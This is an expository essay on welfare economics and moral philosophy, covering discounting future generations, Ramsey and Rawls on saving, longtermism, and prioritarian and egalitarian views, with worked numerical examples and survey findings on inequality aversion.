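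He also doubts that the conclusion explains our reaction to Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. We may instead be objecting to the way the citizens use the child. When he imagines that a child is suffering far away and that people could help only by destroying the city's happiness, he no longer feels that the happiness isn't worth the suffering.

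Giving up the assumption that all populations are comparable hardly helps, because some larger number of tortured lives would still outweigh any amount of happiness. Supporters of the total view reject the premise about torture. They accept that 20 trillion slightly bad lives at −0.1, which sum to −2 trillion, are worse than 10 billion lives at −100, which sum to −1 trillion.

The remaining option is to reject the premise about good lives and hold that some lives are good enough to justify any number of slightly bad ones. Mogensen describes a view of this kind that gives each life two scores, one for what is deep and important and one for more trivial goods and bads. It adds up each score separately across lives and uses the trivial total only to break ties. Barely worthwhile lives, such as those of muzak and potatoes, score zero on what is deep, so no number of them can make up for a tortured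 life, but enough excellent lives can. A million wonderful lives could therefore still outweigh the wretched million.

*Lexical* views rank some goods above any amount of others, and they face a problem with risk. If no number of barely worthwhile lives could make up for one tortured life, then on the most straightforward way of handling probabilities, we should give up a trillion barely worthwhile lives to avoid the slightest chance of a single tortured one. Thomas raises a similar objection to a view Parfit defended late in his career. Baker instead argues against lexical views from the intuition that good and bad lives can outweigh one another.

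## Sacrificing the present for the future, or the future for the present

Nearly all the people who could be added to the population would live in the future, as would many of those we could help by making sacrifices. Maximising total welfare can therefore demand huge sacrifices from people alive now if future welfare counts as much as ours. But if welfare counts for less the later it comes, a small benefit today can outweigh a catastrophe a few centuries away.

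*Pure time preference* means giving welfare less weight merely because it comes later. Economists usually state it as a yearly rate δ, which corresponds to a discount factor β of 1/(1 + δ). Someone with a δ of zero can still discount future goods if later people will be richer.

### Ramsey's rule

Ramsey's 1928 paper was mainly about how much a nation should save. He refused to discount later welfare, calling discounting "ethically indefensible" and attributing it to a weak imagination. In *Discounting Climate Change*, Dasgupta (2008) remarks that Ramsey was stating a belief without arguing for it. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, Arrow (1995) gives the usual argument, which is that moral principles may treat people differently only because of morally relevant facts about them. Being richer is such a fact, but being born later doesn't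 seem to be.

Without discounting, an endless future can contain infinite welfare under many different plans, so the sum can't rank them. Ramsey avoided this by assuming an upper limit to the welfare a society can reach in a year, which he called "bliss". He then looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from bliss over all time, and found this rule:

saving × marginal utility of consumption = bliss − present welfare

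The economist John Maynard Keynes showed Frank Ramsey a simple way to explain his rule for the best rate of saving. Suppose a family saves £300 a year. If it saves £1 less one year, it delays its approach to bliss by 1/300 of a year, and so loses 1/300 of the gap between bliss and its present yearly welfare. It gains the marginal utility of spending that £1. At the best rate of saving, the loss and the gain are equal.

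In Ramsey's illustration, a family has an income of £500, bliss is 8 units of welfare a year, and living on £200 provides 3 units, which is 5 short of bliss. At £200 an extra pound adds about 1/60 of a unit, and 300 × 1/60 is also 5, so the family should save £300 and live on £200. Ramsey admitted that this was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

### What the first generations give up

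A simpler model shows what drives such results. Output is a fixed proportion of a society's wealth, savings add to wealth, and the population is constant. If everyone counts equally apart from any pure time preference, the best share of output to save is:

s = (r − δ) / (ηr)

- *s* is the share of output that society saves.
- *r* is the return on investment, meaning the yearly output from one unit of wealth.
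- *δ* is the rate of pure time preference.
- *η* measures how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises, as before.

For small rates, the derivation takes three steps:

1. A unit saved today becomes 1 + r units next year. Under the best plan it must do equal good either way, so marginal utility has to fall by r − δ a year.
2. Marginal utility falls η times as fast as consumption grows. Consumption therefore grows at (r − δ)/η a year.
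3. Saving a share *s* of output makes wealth grow at *sr* a year. Consumption grows at the same rate as wealth, so sr = (r − δ)/η.

The table starts with a yearly output of 100 units, a return of 4% and a δ of 0.1%.

| η | Share of output saved | Consumption now | In 100 years | In 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 2.5 | 124 | 6,100 |
| 2 | 49% | 51 | 360 | 2,530 |
| 3 | 32.5% | 67.5 | 248 | 909 |

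This society could consume 100 units every year forever. With an η of 1, it instead starts by consuming 2.5 units a year and takes about 95 years to reach 100. Several generations live in poverty to enrich descendants who would already be richer than them.

η matters so much because it determines how much the wealth of later people counts against giving them more. If they consume ten times as much as we do, an extra unit adds a tenth as much to their welfare as to ours when η is 1, and a hundredth as much when η is 2. With the square-root function used earlier, η is only ½ and the formula gives a saving rate of 195%. That is impossible, and it means there is no best plan: postponing consumption further always raises the sum.

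Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, cited the 97.5% saving rate to criticise the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change for the British government, which had set δ at 0.1% and η at 1. He called such a rate "patently absurd". He had little objection to the low δ but blamed the low η, and later suggested values of η between 2 and 4.

Those values have other demanding implications. Suppose one person consumes $360 a year and another $36,000. Dasgupta calculates that with an η of 2, a 1% loss for the poorer person is about as bad as a 50% loss for the richer one, and with an η of 3, it is as bad as a 93% loss. Some people will find that too egalitarian, although it is hard to judge without considering incentives, which the comparison leaves out.

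In *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, Smith (2009) replies that the 97.5% saving rate depends on the return never falling, however much capital a society has. Climate models usually assume diminishing returns. In DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model, the best saving rate is at most 32% with the Stern Review's values, and at most about 26% with an η of 2. This is a good defence of the Review's numbers, but a weaker defence of summing. Arrow argued that an ethical ranking should give acceptable answers in any physically possible world, including one where investment stays very productive.

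Arrow thought η was 1.5 or less, which in the simple model means saving at least two thirds of output if δ is zero. He found this an "unacceptable strain on the present generation" and concluded, very tentatively, that pure time preference should be about 1% a year. But with an η of 1.5 and a return of 4%, a δ of 1% only lowers the saving rate to 50%.

Dasgupta has a better objection to Arrow's solution, which is that time preference favours whoever comes first, whether or not they are poorer. If climate change left later generations poorer than us, a higher δ would favour the richer present, while a higher η would favour the poorer future. So if we object to demanding sacrifices from the poor to benefit the rich, we should raise η rather than δ.

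### Rawls's just savings

Rawls objected to demanding these sacrifices at all. *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (Picchio, 2024) quotes Samuel Freeman's summary that Rawls thought it unfair for earlier generations to give up their good for later ones, just as it is unfair for the least advantaged to give up theirs for a majority. The early generations also get nothing back, since nobody can send goods into the past.

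Rawls couldn't simply apply his own difference principle across generations. If the first generation is the poorest, any saving makes the worst-off people worse off, so nobody should save and everyone stays poor. The saving formula gives the same result if η is infinite.

Rawls therefore proposed a separate *just savings principle*, which asks for little saving while a society is poor and more as it gets richer. Once just institutions are secure, people need only maintain them and the wealth they depend on. In his view, a good and just society doesn't need a high material standard of living, so the duty to keep getting richer ends.

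Rawls never said what the rates should be. In his later work, he suggested choosing the principle that any generation would want all earlier generations to have followed. Critics object that this ignores the first generation, which has nobody before it to benefit from. Picchio defends Rawls's method against this objection but thinks it leads to a different principle, which requires continual growth. If so, the method doesn't protect early generations as much as Rawls hoped.

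In the 1970s, Arrow and Dasgupta examined another possible solution. They assumed that people care about their children, and looked at the plan that is best for the worst-off generation when that concern counts as part of its welfare. According to Suga and Udagawa, Arrow found that consumption and welfare then follow a saw-tooth path, and Dasgupta found that later generations would want to abandon the plan.

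For example, suppose a society has 200 units of wealth, and whatever one generation leaves doubles before the next. Every generation could then consume 100 units. Suppose also that utility is logarithmic and parents count the utility of their children's consumption at 0.8 of their own. The plan that is best for the worst-off generation gives the first generation 83 units, the second 133, the third 83 again, and so on. The first generation accepts less than 100 because its children gain so much, and the second then uses up the extra wealth. But if the second generation applied the same rule afresh to the 233 units it inherits, it would consume only 97 and save more for its own children.

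Arrow doubted that the saw-tooth pattern matched anyone's idea of justice. HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice* attributes the result to the way the two economists modelled family concern. Either way, the result shows that parental concern alone doesn't turn the difference principle into a sensible savings rule. One compromise gives weight to both the discounted sum and the worst-off generation. *The Mixed Bentham-Rawls Intertemporal Choice Criterion and Rawls’ Just Savings Principle* proves that this leaves a smaller gap between the poorest and richest generations than using the discounted sum alone.

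Saving also competes with helping poor people who are already alive. Dasgupta cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who noted that rich countries profess great concern about climate change but give very little aid. Schelling thought it would be fairer and more efficient to build up poor economies now and deal with the climate later, when people are richer. Dasgupta answers that rich countries are largely responsible for the damage their emissions will do, whereas poverty today has many causes, including bad government that outsiders can't easily change. He also expects much of the damage to fall on poor people in the tropics. That is a good reason to cut emissions, but it doesn't show that today's poor have a weaker claim to help.

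### Discounting people by date

Pure time preference protects people living now, but it greatly disadvantages people who live later. The table shows how many later deaths one death now would outweigh.

| Rate of pure time preference | In 100 years | In 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 145 |
| 3% | 19 | 2.6 million |

If we discount future welfare at 1% a year, we should let 144 people die in 500 years' time to prevent one death now. Schmidt and Juijn (2021) point out in *Economic inequality and the long-term future* that, over a long enough period, any positive discount rate lets us sacrifice millions of lives to prevent a single headache today.

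The rate also matters for decisions over a few decades. According to Dasgupta, the Stern Review put the damage from an extra ton of carbon at about $310, while Nordhaus, who started with a δ of 3%, put it at about $13. Using the Review's δ in Nordhaus's model raised his figure to about $150.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared distance in time with distance in space. If someone shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a person there, it is no excuse that the victim was far away. Parfit thought it equally irrelevant that a victim will live far in the future. He granted that people who discount often have good reasons in mind, but argued that none of them is really about dates:

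- Predictions about the distant future are more often wrong. We should then discount unlikely effects, however soon they would come, and not a distant harm that we can predict with confidence.
- Later people may be richer. But that reduces the value of giving them goods, and gives us no reason to care less about their pain or death.
- We may favour our own children over strangers. But this doesn't entitle us to harm strangers, and most of us don't think our obligations shrink by a fixed percentage each year.
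- Equal concern for the future may demand too much. We should then say that no generation has to make more than a certain sacrifice, instead of pretending that later deaths matter less.

The last point is a strong reply to Arrow. A limit on sacrifice would protect a poor generation from having to save 97.5% of its output, but would not allow it to bury dangerous waste under its descendants' homes. However, it is hard to say where the limit lies.

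Nordhaus defended his choice of δ and η differently, on the grounds that they fit how people actually save and invest. Dasgupta sees something democratic in this, but thinks markets are a poor guide when emissions do damage that nobody pays for. The people who will suffer most of that damage also take no part in today's markets.

Parfit's view is compatible with one common reason for a positive δ, which is that humanity might go extinct. The Stern Review set δ at 0.1% a year for this reason. With a 0.1% annual risk of extinction, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving the next century, so welfare in 100 years counts for about 90% as much as welfare now.

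### Generations without end

If there were infinitely many generations, treating them equally might not be possible. Suppose every odd-numbered generation has a welfare of 1 and every even-numbered one has 0. By the Pareto principle, raising the second generation to 1 is an improvement. But infinitely many generations still have 1 and infinitely many still have 0, so we could have reached the same pattern by rearranging the original welfare levels among the generations. If such rearrangements make no difference, the change isn't an improvement.

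We can escape this contradiction by allowing rearrangements among only a finite number of generations. But the economist Tjalling Koopmans and, later, Diamond showed that no ranking of all endless welfare streams can treat generations equally in even this limited sense, obey the Pareto principle, and be continuous. A ranking is continuous if very small changes in welfare never cause sudden jumps in it. Koopmans concluded that a continuous ranking that obeys the Pareto principle must show some impatience.

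Arrow illustrates the difficulty with an example in which only the first generation can invest. Each unit that generation gives up provides a small benefit in every later period, for ever. Without discounting, the benefits add up to infinity, so the first generation should always give up more, however little it has left.

These results don't show that 1% is the right rate, or that later people matter less. Koopmans's conditions allow a rate as close to zero as we like. Humanity also won't last for ever, and Dasgupta notes that a constant yearly risk of extinction has the same effect in the sum as discounting. This usually makes the total finite again, so everyone who will actually live can count equally.

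But this makes Arrow's problem only slightly less severe. Suppose people consume 100 units a year, utility is logarithmic, and each unit given up this year yields 0.01 units in every later year. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, humanity can expect about 1,000 more years. People should then live on about 10 units this year so that everyone afterwards can have 100.9 units a year. Giving up 90% of a year's consumption to make others less than 1% richer is much like leaving Jones in pain for the sake of the football viewers.

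Discounting avoids sacrificing the present for the future by making distant generations count for almost nothing. *Sustainable Development* (2013), by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky, proposes axioms under which neither the present nor the future may dictate society's choices. Most people want this, but ruling out dictatorship by either side does not settle how much each should count.

### Longtermism

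The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill accept that the future may dominate. As Schmidt and Juijn present it in the published version of their paper, which appeared in 2023, *strong longtermism* is the view that improving the long-run future should be our main moral priority. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Welfare counts equally whenever it occurs.
2. The future could contain vastly more people than are alive today.
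3. Some things we can do now predictably change how likely humanity is to survive, or how well it will fare over the very long run.
4. The expected long-run effects of these actions are therefore much larger than their effects on people alive today.

For example, suppose if humanity survives, another 10 trillion people will be born at an even rate over the next 100,000 years. One programme would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million, adding 10 million lives in expectation. For the same money, we could save 10,000 people who will otherwise die this year. If all these lives are equally good, the programme is a thousand times better. With pure time preference of 1% a year, the 10 million future lives would count for only as much as 10,000 present ones, so the two options would be equally good.

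Supporters of the second option can point out that the 10,000 people exist, will die without our help, and have a strong claim to it. They can add that if humanity dies out, the 10 trillion will never exist, so none of them will have lost anything. This objection depends on the view that we have no reason to create happy people, which has the problems described in the last section. It also doesn't apply to actions that improve the lives of whoever will exist, such as preventing permanent damage to the climate. Extinction would also kill the people alive at the time. With 8 billion people alive today, a one-in-a-million reduction in an immediate risk saves 8,000 of them in expectation, almost as many as the 10,000 saved by the second option.

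Another objection comes from partial aggregationists, who ignore claims that are much weaker than those competing with them. Before we know whether the programme will make a difference, it offers each of the 10 trillion possible people only a one-in-a-million chance of benefiting, while each of the 10,000 faces almost certain death. Partial aggregationists could therefore ignore the claims of all 10 trillion. But if the programme does prevent extinction, each of those people gains a whole life, which is a substantial benefit. So the verdict depends on whether we compare people's chances or their outcomes, and partial aggregationists disagree about that.

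Longtermists reply that the stakes are high enough to matter on almost any view. Schmidt and Juijn (2023) explain that most people who reject consequentialism still accept a duty to do good, and many think this duty can override others when enough good is at stake. This reply works against someone who accepts adding up people's welfare and also recognises rights, but not against someone who denies that tiny chances for trillions of people add up to high stakes.

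The most serious practical objection is that we may not know what our actions will do. If the programme reduces the risk by one in a billion instead of one in a million, it adds 10,000 expected lives and is no better than saving people now. Nobody can measure such a small difference in risk. If the programme *increases* the risk by one in a million, expected lives fall by 10 million.

Schmidt and Juijn accept that everything we do, even helping someone across the street, has unpredictable effects. They think we can ignore these effects when we have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones. But they argue that it would be irrational, for example, for a government planning its nuclear strategy to ignore the risk of ending civilisation. Both points seem right, but many decisions fall between these extremes. Economic growth, for instance, may speed up dangerous technology but also help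 societies protect themselves, and Schmidt and Juijn can't say how much weight each effect deserves.

Many effects also fade. If a benefit has a 1% chance of disappearing each year, its expected size after 500 years is about 1/152 of the original, nearly the same as if we had discounted it at 1% a year. This gives us a reason to focus on present needs when we choose among ordinary policies, even if we count future people equally. The same reasoning doesn't apply to extinction, because extinction is permanent.

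The same kind of calculation can also give a reason not to risk lives now for a richer future. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people, and so might bring either enormous growth or human extinction. They find that a planner who maximises welfare would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop such AI at all if the risk can't be removed. This result can reverse only if welfare at a given moment has no upper limit.

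Suppose η is 2 and welfare is 5 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. Welfare is then 4 today and can never reach 5, so no amount of growth could justify a 20% risk of losing everything. If η were 1, welfare would be logarithmic and have no upper limit, so enough growth could justify any risk short of certain extinction. A low η again favours sacrificing people now for the sake of much richer people later.

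### Whether inequality harms the future

Schmidt and Juijn argue that reducing inequality would serve both the future and people who are badly off today, two concerns that have so far seemed to compete. They consider how small reductions in income inequality within rich countries would affect total welfare over three periods, leaving aside how governments would achieve the reductions.

For the next 50 years, their case rests mainly on diminishing marginal utility. Studies find that doubling a household's income goes with a rise of about 0.3 points in life satisfaction, whatever its starting income. Raising someone's income from $10,000 to $20,000 should therefore do as much good as raising someone else's from $80,000 to $160,000, at an eighth of the cost.

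Over 500 to 1,000 years, growth could matter more. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that we should prioritise sustainable growth because it compounds. Suppose each doubling of national income raises average life satisfaction by 0.1 points. An economy that grows at 4% a year instead of 3% doubles about seven more times in 500 years, so people end up about 0.7 points more satisfied. If redistribution slowed growth by one percentage point, it might do more harm than good.

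But redistribution may not slow growth. Schmidt and Juijn rely most on a 2014 study of OECD countries by Federico Cingano, which found that a one-point fall in the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 100, was associated with about 0.15 percentage points more growth a year. The gap between the poorest 40% and everyone else seemed to matter most, while the very rich getting richer did not seem to reduce growth. Cingano's review of earlier research found about as many studies linking inequality to faster growth as to slower growth, so Schmidt and Juijn conclude only that inequality is more likely to slow growth than to speed it up. They also cite evidence that inequality has recently been associated with higher carbon emissions in rich countries.

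Schmidt and Juijn's argument about the very long run is more speculative. Inequality may let rich people capture political institutions, reduce trust and increase polarisation, all of which could make it harder for countries to cooperate against threats to human survival. One study found a correlation of up to 0.95 between income inequality and polarisation in the US House of Representatives, depending on the period. They acknowledge that polarisation may instead increase inequality, or that something else may cause both.

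Schmidt and Juijn also consider whether inequality might help, since rich donors pay for much of the research on existential risk and rich people may be more patient. They answer that modest reductions in income inequality would still leave plenty of wealthy donors, and that wanting a good return over the next few decades is very different from caring about people thousands of years from now.

This makes it reasonable to doubt that equality is bad for the future. The evidence that equality reduces the risk of extinction is much weaker, since each link in the argument is uncertain. If total welfare over the whole future is what matters, the case for equality depends on whether it raises or lowers that risk, even very slightly. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-million change in the risk of extinction was worth 10 million lives. If inequality reduced the risk by that amount, the same reasoning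 would favour more inequality, even if thousands of poor people died as a result.

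## Giving extra weight to the worse off

Several philosophers have proposed replacing the sum of welfare with objectives under which a benefit to someone badly off can count for more than a larger benefit to someone well off.

*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995) begins with an example of Nagel's. A family has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. They could move to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish, or to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city, so a utilitarian would choose the suburb. Nagel thought that helping the disabled child was more urgent, which is a reason to choose the city, though not always a decisive one.

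### Four views and their formulas

This concern can take at least four forms. With a fixed group of people, they are:

- *Prioritarianism.* A benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. The formula is W = Σᵢ f(uᵢ), where f rises with welfare but ever more slowly.
- *Egalitarianism.* It is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Nearly all egalitarians also care how much welfare there is, so a simple formula for two people is W = u₁ + u₂ − μ|u₁ − u₂|, where μ measures how much the gap matters.
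- *Leximin.* The better outcome is the one whose worst-off person has more welfare. If there is a tie, we compare the next worst off, and so on. No single number can record all these comparisons, so economists often use the simpler *maximin* rule, W = min(uᵢ), which ignores everyone except the worst off.
- *Sufficientarianism.* What matters is that people have enough. One version minimises the total shortfall below a threshold T, so that W = −Σᵢ max(0, T − uᵢ).

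Parfit compares priority with diminishing marginal utility, but here an extra unit of welfare itself matters less the more welfare someone has. A prioritarian thinks that helping a badly off person is urgent whether or not anyone else is better off, just as climbers at high altitude would find it equally hard to breathe if nobody were lower down.

### How A and B would share 100 units

We can apply these views to A, who gets welfare of 2√c from c units of goods, and B, who gets √c. For sufficientarianism, we assume that the threshold is 6 and that once both people reach it, the remaining goods go wherever they add most welfare.

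| Objective | Division (A / B) | A's welfare | B's welfare | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of u | 80 / 20 | 17.89 | 4.47 | 22.36 |
| Sufficiency, T = 6 | 64 / 36 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Priority, sum of √u | 61 / 39 | 15.67 | 6.22 | 21.88 |
| Priority, sum of ln u | 50 / 50 | 14.14 | 7.07 | 21.21 |
| Priority, sum of −1/u | 39 / 61 | 12.43 | 7.83 | 20.27 |
| Equality, μ = ½ | 31 / 69 | 11.09 | 8.32 | 19.41 |
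| Leximin | 20 / 80 | 8.94 | 8.94 | 17.89 |

Mild priority still gives B less than half. The three prioritarian rules belong to one family, f(u) = u^(1−γ)/(1−γ), in which a higher γ means more priority and γ = 1 stands for the logarithm. In this example, each person's share is proportional to their efficiency raised to the power 2(1 − γ)/(1 + γ), so B gets half when γ is 1 and more than half only when γ is above 1. Someone who thinks a disabled person should never get less than others because of the disability therefore needs to give the worse off quite strong priority.

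The prioritarian division also depends on where welfare is zero, even though nobody is being added or removed. If we add 10 to everyone's welfare, the sum-maximising division stays the same, but the logarithmic rule gives about 61/39 instead of 50/50. A prioritarian therefore needs to know the neutral level to divide a cake. The logarithm and −1/u also don't work for negative welfare, so a prioritarian needs a different function to cover lives below zero.

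The sufficientarian result similarly depends on T. If T is 20, A and B cannot both reach it, and minimising their total shortfall gives 80/20 again, because below the threshold this formula adds up welfare.

Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, favours a threshold for a different reason. Prioritarians must care whether a small benefit goes to someone very well off or to someone even better off. Crisp's counterexample is handing out fine wine in Beverly Hills, where it seems not to matter whether the rich or the super-rich get it. On his view, the worse off have priority only while they are badly off enough to call for compassion. This seems right about the wine, but it makes a great deal depend on the threshold, even though people just above it may be only slightly better off than people just below.

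### Leximin's refusal to trade

Leximin protects B completely, but A's loss can be extreme. If B's efficiency falls from 1 to 0.01, an equal split leaves A with a welfare of 14.14 and B with 0.07. Leximin gives B all but 0.0025 of the 100 units, which leaves both of them at 0.1. Compared with the equal split, A loses 14.04 units of welfare so that B can gain 0.03.

The logarithmic rule would keep the split at 50/50, and the −1/u rule would give B about 97 units. Priority lets us choose how much of A's welfare to give up for a small improvement in B's. Parfit admits that the view does not specify how much priority to give, and that we have to use our judgement. Leximin requires no such judgement, because it would give up whatever welfare A has for B's last 0.03.

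### Levelling down

Egalitarians face an objection that prioritarians avoid. Suppose A and B have 50 units each, which gives A a welfare of 14.14 and B a welfare of 7.07. A fire then destroys 37.5 of A's units, which lowers A's welfare to 7.07 as well. This removes the inequality, so an egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that the fire made things better in one way, although it helped nobody. Parfit calls this the *Levelling Down Objection*. In his more disturbing version, half the people in the world are blind, and such an egalitarian must say that blinding everyone else would be better in one way.

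An egalitarian does not have to want any of this to happen. With μ at ½, the fire lowers W from 17.68 to 14.14, and levelling down lowers W whenever μ is below 1. Parfit (2012) answers that reaching the right overall verdict is not enough, and that we should also reject theories that make implausible claims about *which facts* make an outcome better.

Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, because it is unfair. He does not think we should blind anybody, since "equality is not all that matters". He thinks the levelling down objection gets most of its force from what he calls the Slogan, the principle that one outcome can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone in some respect.

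Temkin argues against the Slogan with two examples. The first resembles Parfit's case of the woman who could wait three months to conceive. A generation uses up natural resources and has children immediately. Most people think this is worse than waiting, but nobody is worse off, because waiting would have produced different children. In the second example, the worst mass murderers enjoy a better afterlife than the saints. Improving the murderers' afterlife harms nobody, yet many people think it makes the outcome worse in one way. John Broome replies that the injustice is bad for the saints. Temkin answers that the saints might not know about the murderers, or might even be happy for them.

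These examples show that the Slogan is much less secure than it looks, but not that there is anything good about A's fire. Someone can reject the Slogan, agree with Temkin about the murderers, and still find it absurd to welcome a loss that helps nobody.

Temkin also reports Ingmar Persson's argument that prioritarians are in a similar position. Suppose we can give the same benefit to a well-off person or a badly off one. Prioritarians think the outcome is better if the badly off person gets it, although that person would gain no more than the well-off person would. Like egalitarians, they judge outcomes by something besides how much people benefit, so they can't appeal to the principle that only effects on people matter. This removes one argument for preferring priority to equality, but prioritarians can still say that they never have to welcome a loss that benefits nobody.

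Other egalitarians avoid the objection by claiming that inequality is unjust rather than bad in itself, and that injustice requires someone to have acted wrongly. But this gives them little basis for objecting to inequality that nobody caused. In Parfit's Divided World, two halves of humanity do not know about each other. One half has a welfare level of 100 and the other 200, and Parfit compares this with everyone being at 140. If nobody has acted wrongly, these egalitarians cannot object that the inequality is unjust.

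Parfit suggests that concern for the worse off could explain a preference for 140, but it does so only if the priority is strong. The sum of √u is larger in the unequal world (24.1 against 23.7), and the sum of ln u is also slightly larger there. The sum of −1/u is larger with everyone at 140. As Temkin points out, priority also permits vast increases in inequality that help the worse off only slightly, and it counts gains to the very richest as improvements when nobody else loses, so it will not satisfy people who object to inequality itself.

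### Priority and a person's own prospects

The most discussed objection to prioritarianism comes from Otsuka and Voorhoeve's *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009). In their example, a young adult in perfect health learns that she will soon develop either a slight impairment, which makes it hard to walk more than two kilometres, or a very severe one. The two are equally likely and each has a treatment, but she can take only one treatment and must take it before she knows which impairment she will develop.

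| Treatment | Welfare if the impairment is slight | Welfare if it is very severe | Expected welfare | Expected √welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the slight impairment | 95 | 20 | 57.5 | 7.11 |
| For the very severe impairment | 70 | 40 | 55 | 7.35 |

The treatment for the slight impairment gives her the better prospects, and it seems reasonable for a stranger acting on her behalf to choose it. A prioritarian who weights possible outcomes by √u would choose the other treatment, which is worse for the only person it affects, as far as anyone can tell in advance.

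Now suppose we know that one of two people will develop the slight impairment and the other the very severe one, and we can treat only one of them. It seems right to favour the person who will be worse off, even though they would gain 20 and the other person would gain 25. The prioritarian calculation is the same as before, apart from a factor of two. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that prioritarianism overlooks the difference between trade-offs within one life and trade-offs between lives. In *Equality versus Priority*, they argue that egalitarian views better respect both "the unity of the individual and the separateness of persons".

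Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, replies that giving priority to the worse off is itself a plausible response to the separateness of persons. Porter allows that the view may disregard the unity of the individual, but denies that this counts straightforwardly against a theory of how to distribute benefits between people. It is fair to limit prioritarian claims in this way, but we then need another theory for the single patient, and real policies affect many people who each face their own risks.

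Otsuka and Voorhoeve's *Reply to Crisp* discusses Crisp's example of such a case, in which each of a group of orphans faces the risk. Treating the slight impairment would maximise each orphan's expected welfare, so we can justify it to every one of them, but not to a child we already knew would develop the very severe impairment.

Prioritarians can avoid overruling people's own expectations by applying the weights to each person's *expected* welfare. Since √57.5 is greater than √55, they would then give the young adult the treatment that is better for her. But suppose a coin toss will leave one of two people at 95 and the other at 20. Each person's expected welfare is 57.5, so this version prefers the toss to giving both of them 55 for certain, even though the toss is sure to leave someone at 20. It also drops the requirement, used in Harsanyi's theorem, that society's preferences obey expected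 utility theory. Prioritarians have to accept one set of problems or the other, and for policies that are certain to leave someone very badly off, overruling people's expectations seems to be the smaller problem.

### Whole lives or moments

We also have to decide what counts as being worse off. Suppose Xenia has had 69 years at a welfare of 9 and is now having a terrible year at 1. Yusuf has had 70 years at 4, including this one. We can raise one person's welfare this year by one unit. Over their whole lives, Xenia has 622 units and Yusuf 280, so a prioritarian who looks at whole lives helps Yusuf. If we look only at the present, Xenia is much worse off and has priority.

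Most prioritarians and egalitarians, including Nagel and Rawls, have focused on whole lives. This approach appeals because good years can make up for bad ones within a life. But it also means that someone who is miserable now may have a weak claim to help because they were happy decades ago.

The philosopher Dennis McKerlie thought this gave too little weight to how people fare at particular times. In his best-known example, lords and peasants change places halfway through their lives, so that everyone's life contains the same amount of privilege and servitude. Someone who cares only about equality between whole lives has no reason to object, even though half the population is always serving the other half.

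Applying priority to moments creates the opposite problem. A person who has one year at 9 and another at 1 has a total of 10 units. Two years at 4.5 would give her only 9, but the sum of √u would rise from 4 to 4.24. The planner would make her life worse overall to make it more even, much like overruling the young adult's choice of treatment.

Parfit mentions another possibility, giving priority to urgent *needs*. Suppose we can either slightly relieve a painful illness that sometimes afflicts rich people, or pay for seaside holidays for the same number of poor people. Everyone involved would rather have the holiday than that amount of relief. Someone might still think relieving the pain comes first. Parfit doesn't find this view absurd, but points out that it isn't egalitarian, because it gives a smaller benefit to people who are better off.

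It may be best to give some weight both to how well a person's whole life goes and to how much they are suffering now. That would let Xenia's terrible year count without treating her as if she had always been miserable, but it would add another weight that nobody knows how to set.

### Changing the population

None of these views was designed to compare populations of different sizes, and extending them to do so can make the earlier problems worse. Suppose a prioritarian adds up the square root of each person's welfare, √u, over everyone who ever lives. A million people at 100 then score 10 million. About 22.4 million people at 0.2 are enough to outrank them, even though their total welfare is only about 4.5 million, against 100 million for the happy population. On the total view, it would take more than 500 million people at 0.2.

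Replacement also becomes easier to justify. Suppose someone would have a lifetime welfare of 400, but if they are killed halfway through, they will have only 200 and a new person with a lifetime welfare of 100 will replace them. The total falls from 400 to 300, so the killing is wrong on the total view. But the sum of the square roots rises from 20 (√400) to 24.1 (√200 + √100), so the killing is justified under priority over whole lives. This is because the first units of welfare in a new life count for more than the later units in an existing one.

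The −1/u rule has the reverse fault, because it gives each person a negative score, however good their life is, and so counts every birth as making things worse. Under leximin, adding someone at 60 to a world where everyone else is at 100 makes that world worse, because the newcomer would be the worst off. Prioritarians can subtract a critical level or average their scores, but they then face the difficulties of critical levels and averages again. Extra weight for the worse off helps to distribute welfare among people who will exist anyway, and it should probably be used only for that.

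### What people in Britain chose

One way to choose the weights is to ask people. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) reports an April 2025 survey of 300 people in the UK, selected to match the population in age, sex and voting intention. The survey described five imaginary lives, ranging from someone who loves their job, family and sport to someone who is lonely, short of money and too ill to work. The typical respondent rated these lives 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 for life satisfaction.

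Respondents then faced two kinds of choice. As patients, they could keep the middle of three lives or take a medical gamble that would lead to either the better life or the worse one. As policymakers, they could give everyone the middle life or choose a policy that would raise some people and lower others, without knowing which group they themselves would be in. The chance of the worse outcome started at one in two and fell in steps, to as low as one in a million, until the respondent accepted the risk.

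The median respondent treated a loss to themselves as about 2.2 times as important as a matching gain. For society, the figure was 6.1 in each choice that did not involve death. If everyone could be at 6, for example, the median respondent would accept a policy that moved people to either 8 or 4 only if fewer than about one in seven ended up at 4. As a patient, the same respondent would accept a risk of almost one in three of ending up at 4.

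In the choices that did not involve death, 79% of respondents were averse to personal risk, 87% were averse to inequality, and 73% were more averse to inequality than to risk. Harsanyi's observer, who treats society as a gamble over whose life to lead, would be equally averse to both. Aversion to inequality was not significantly related to political views.

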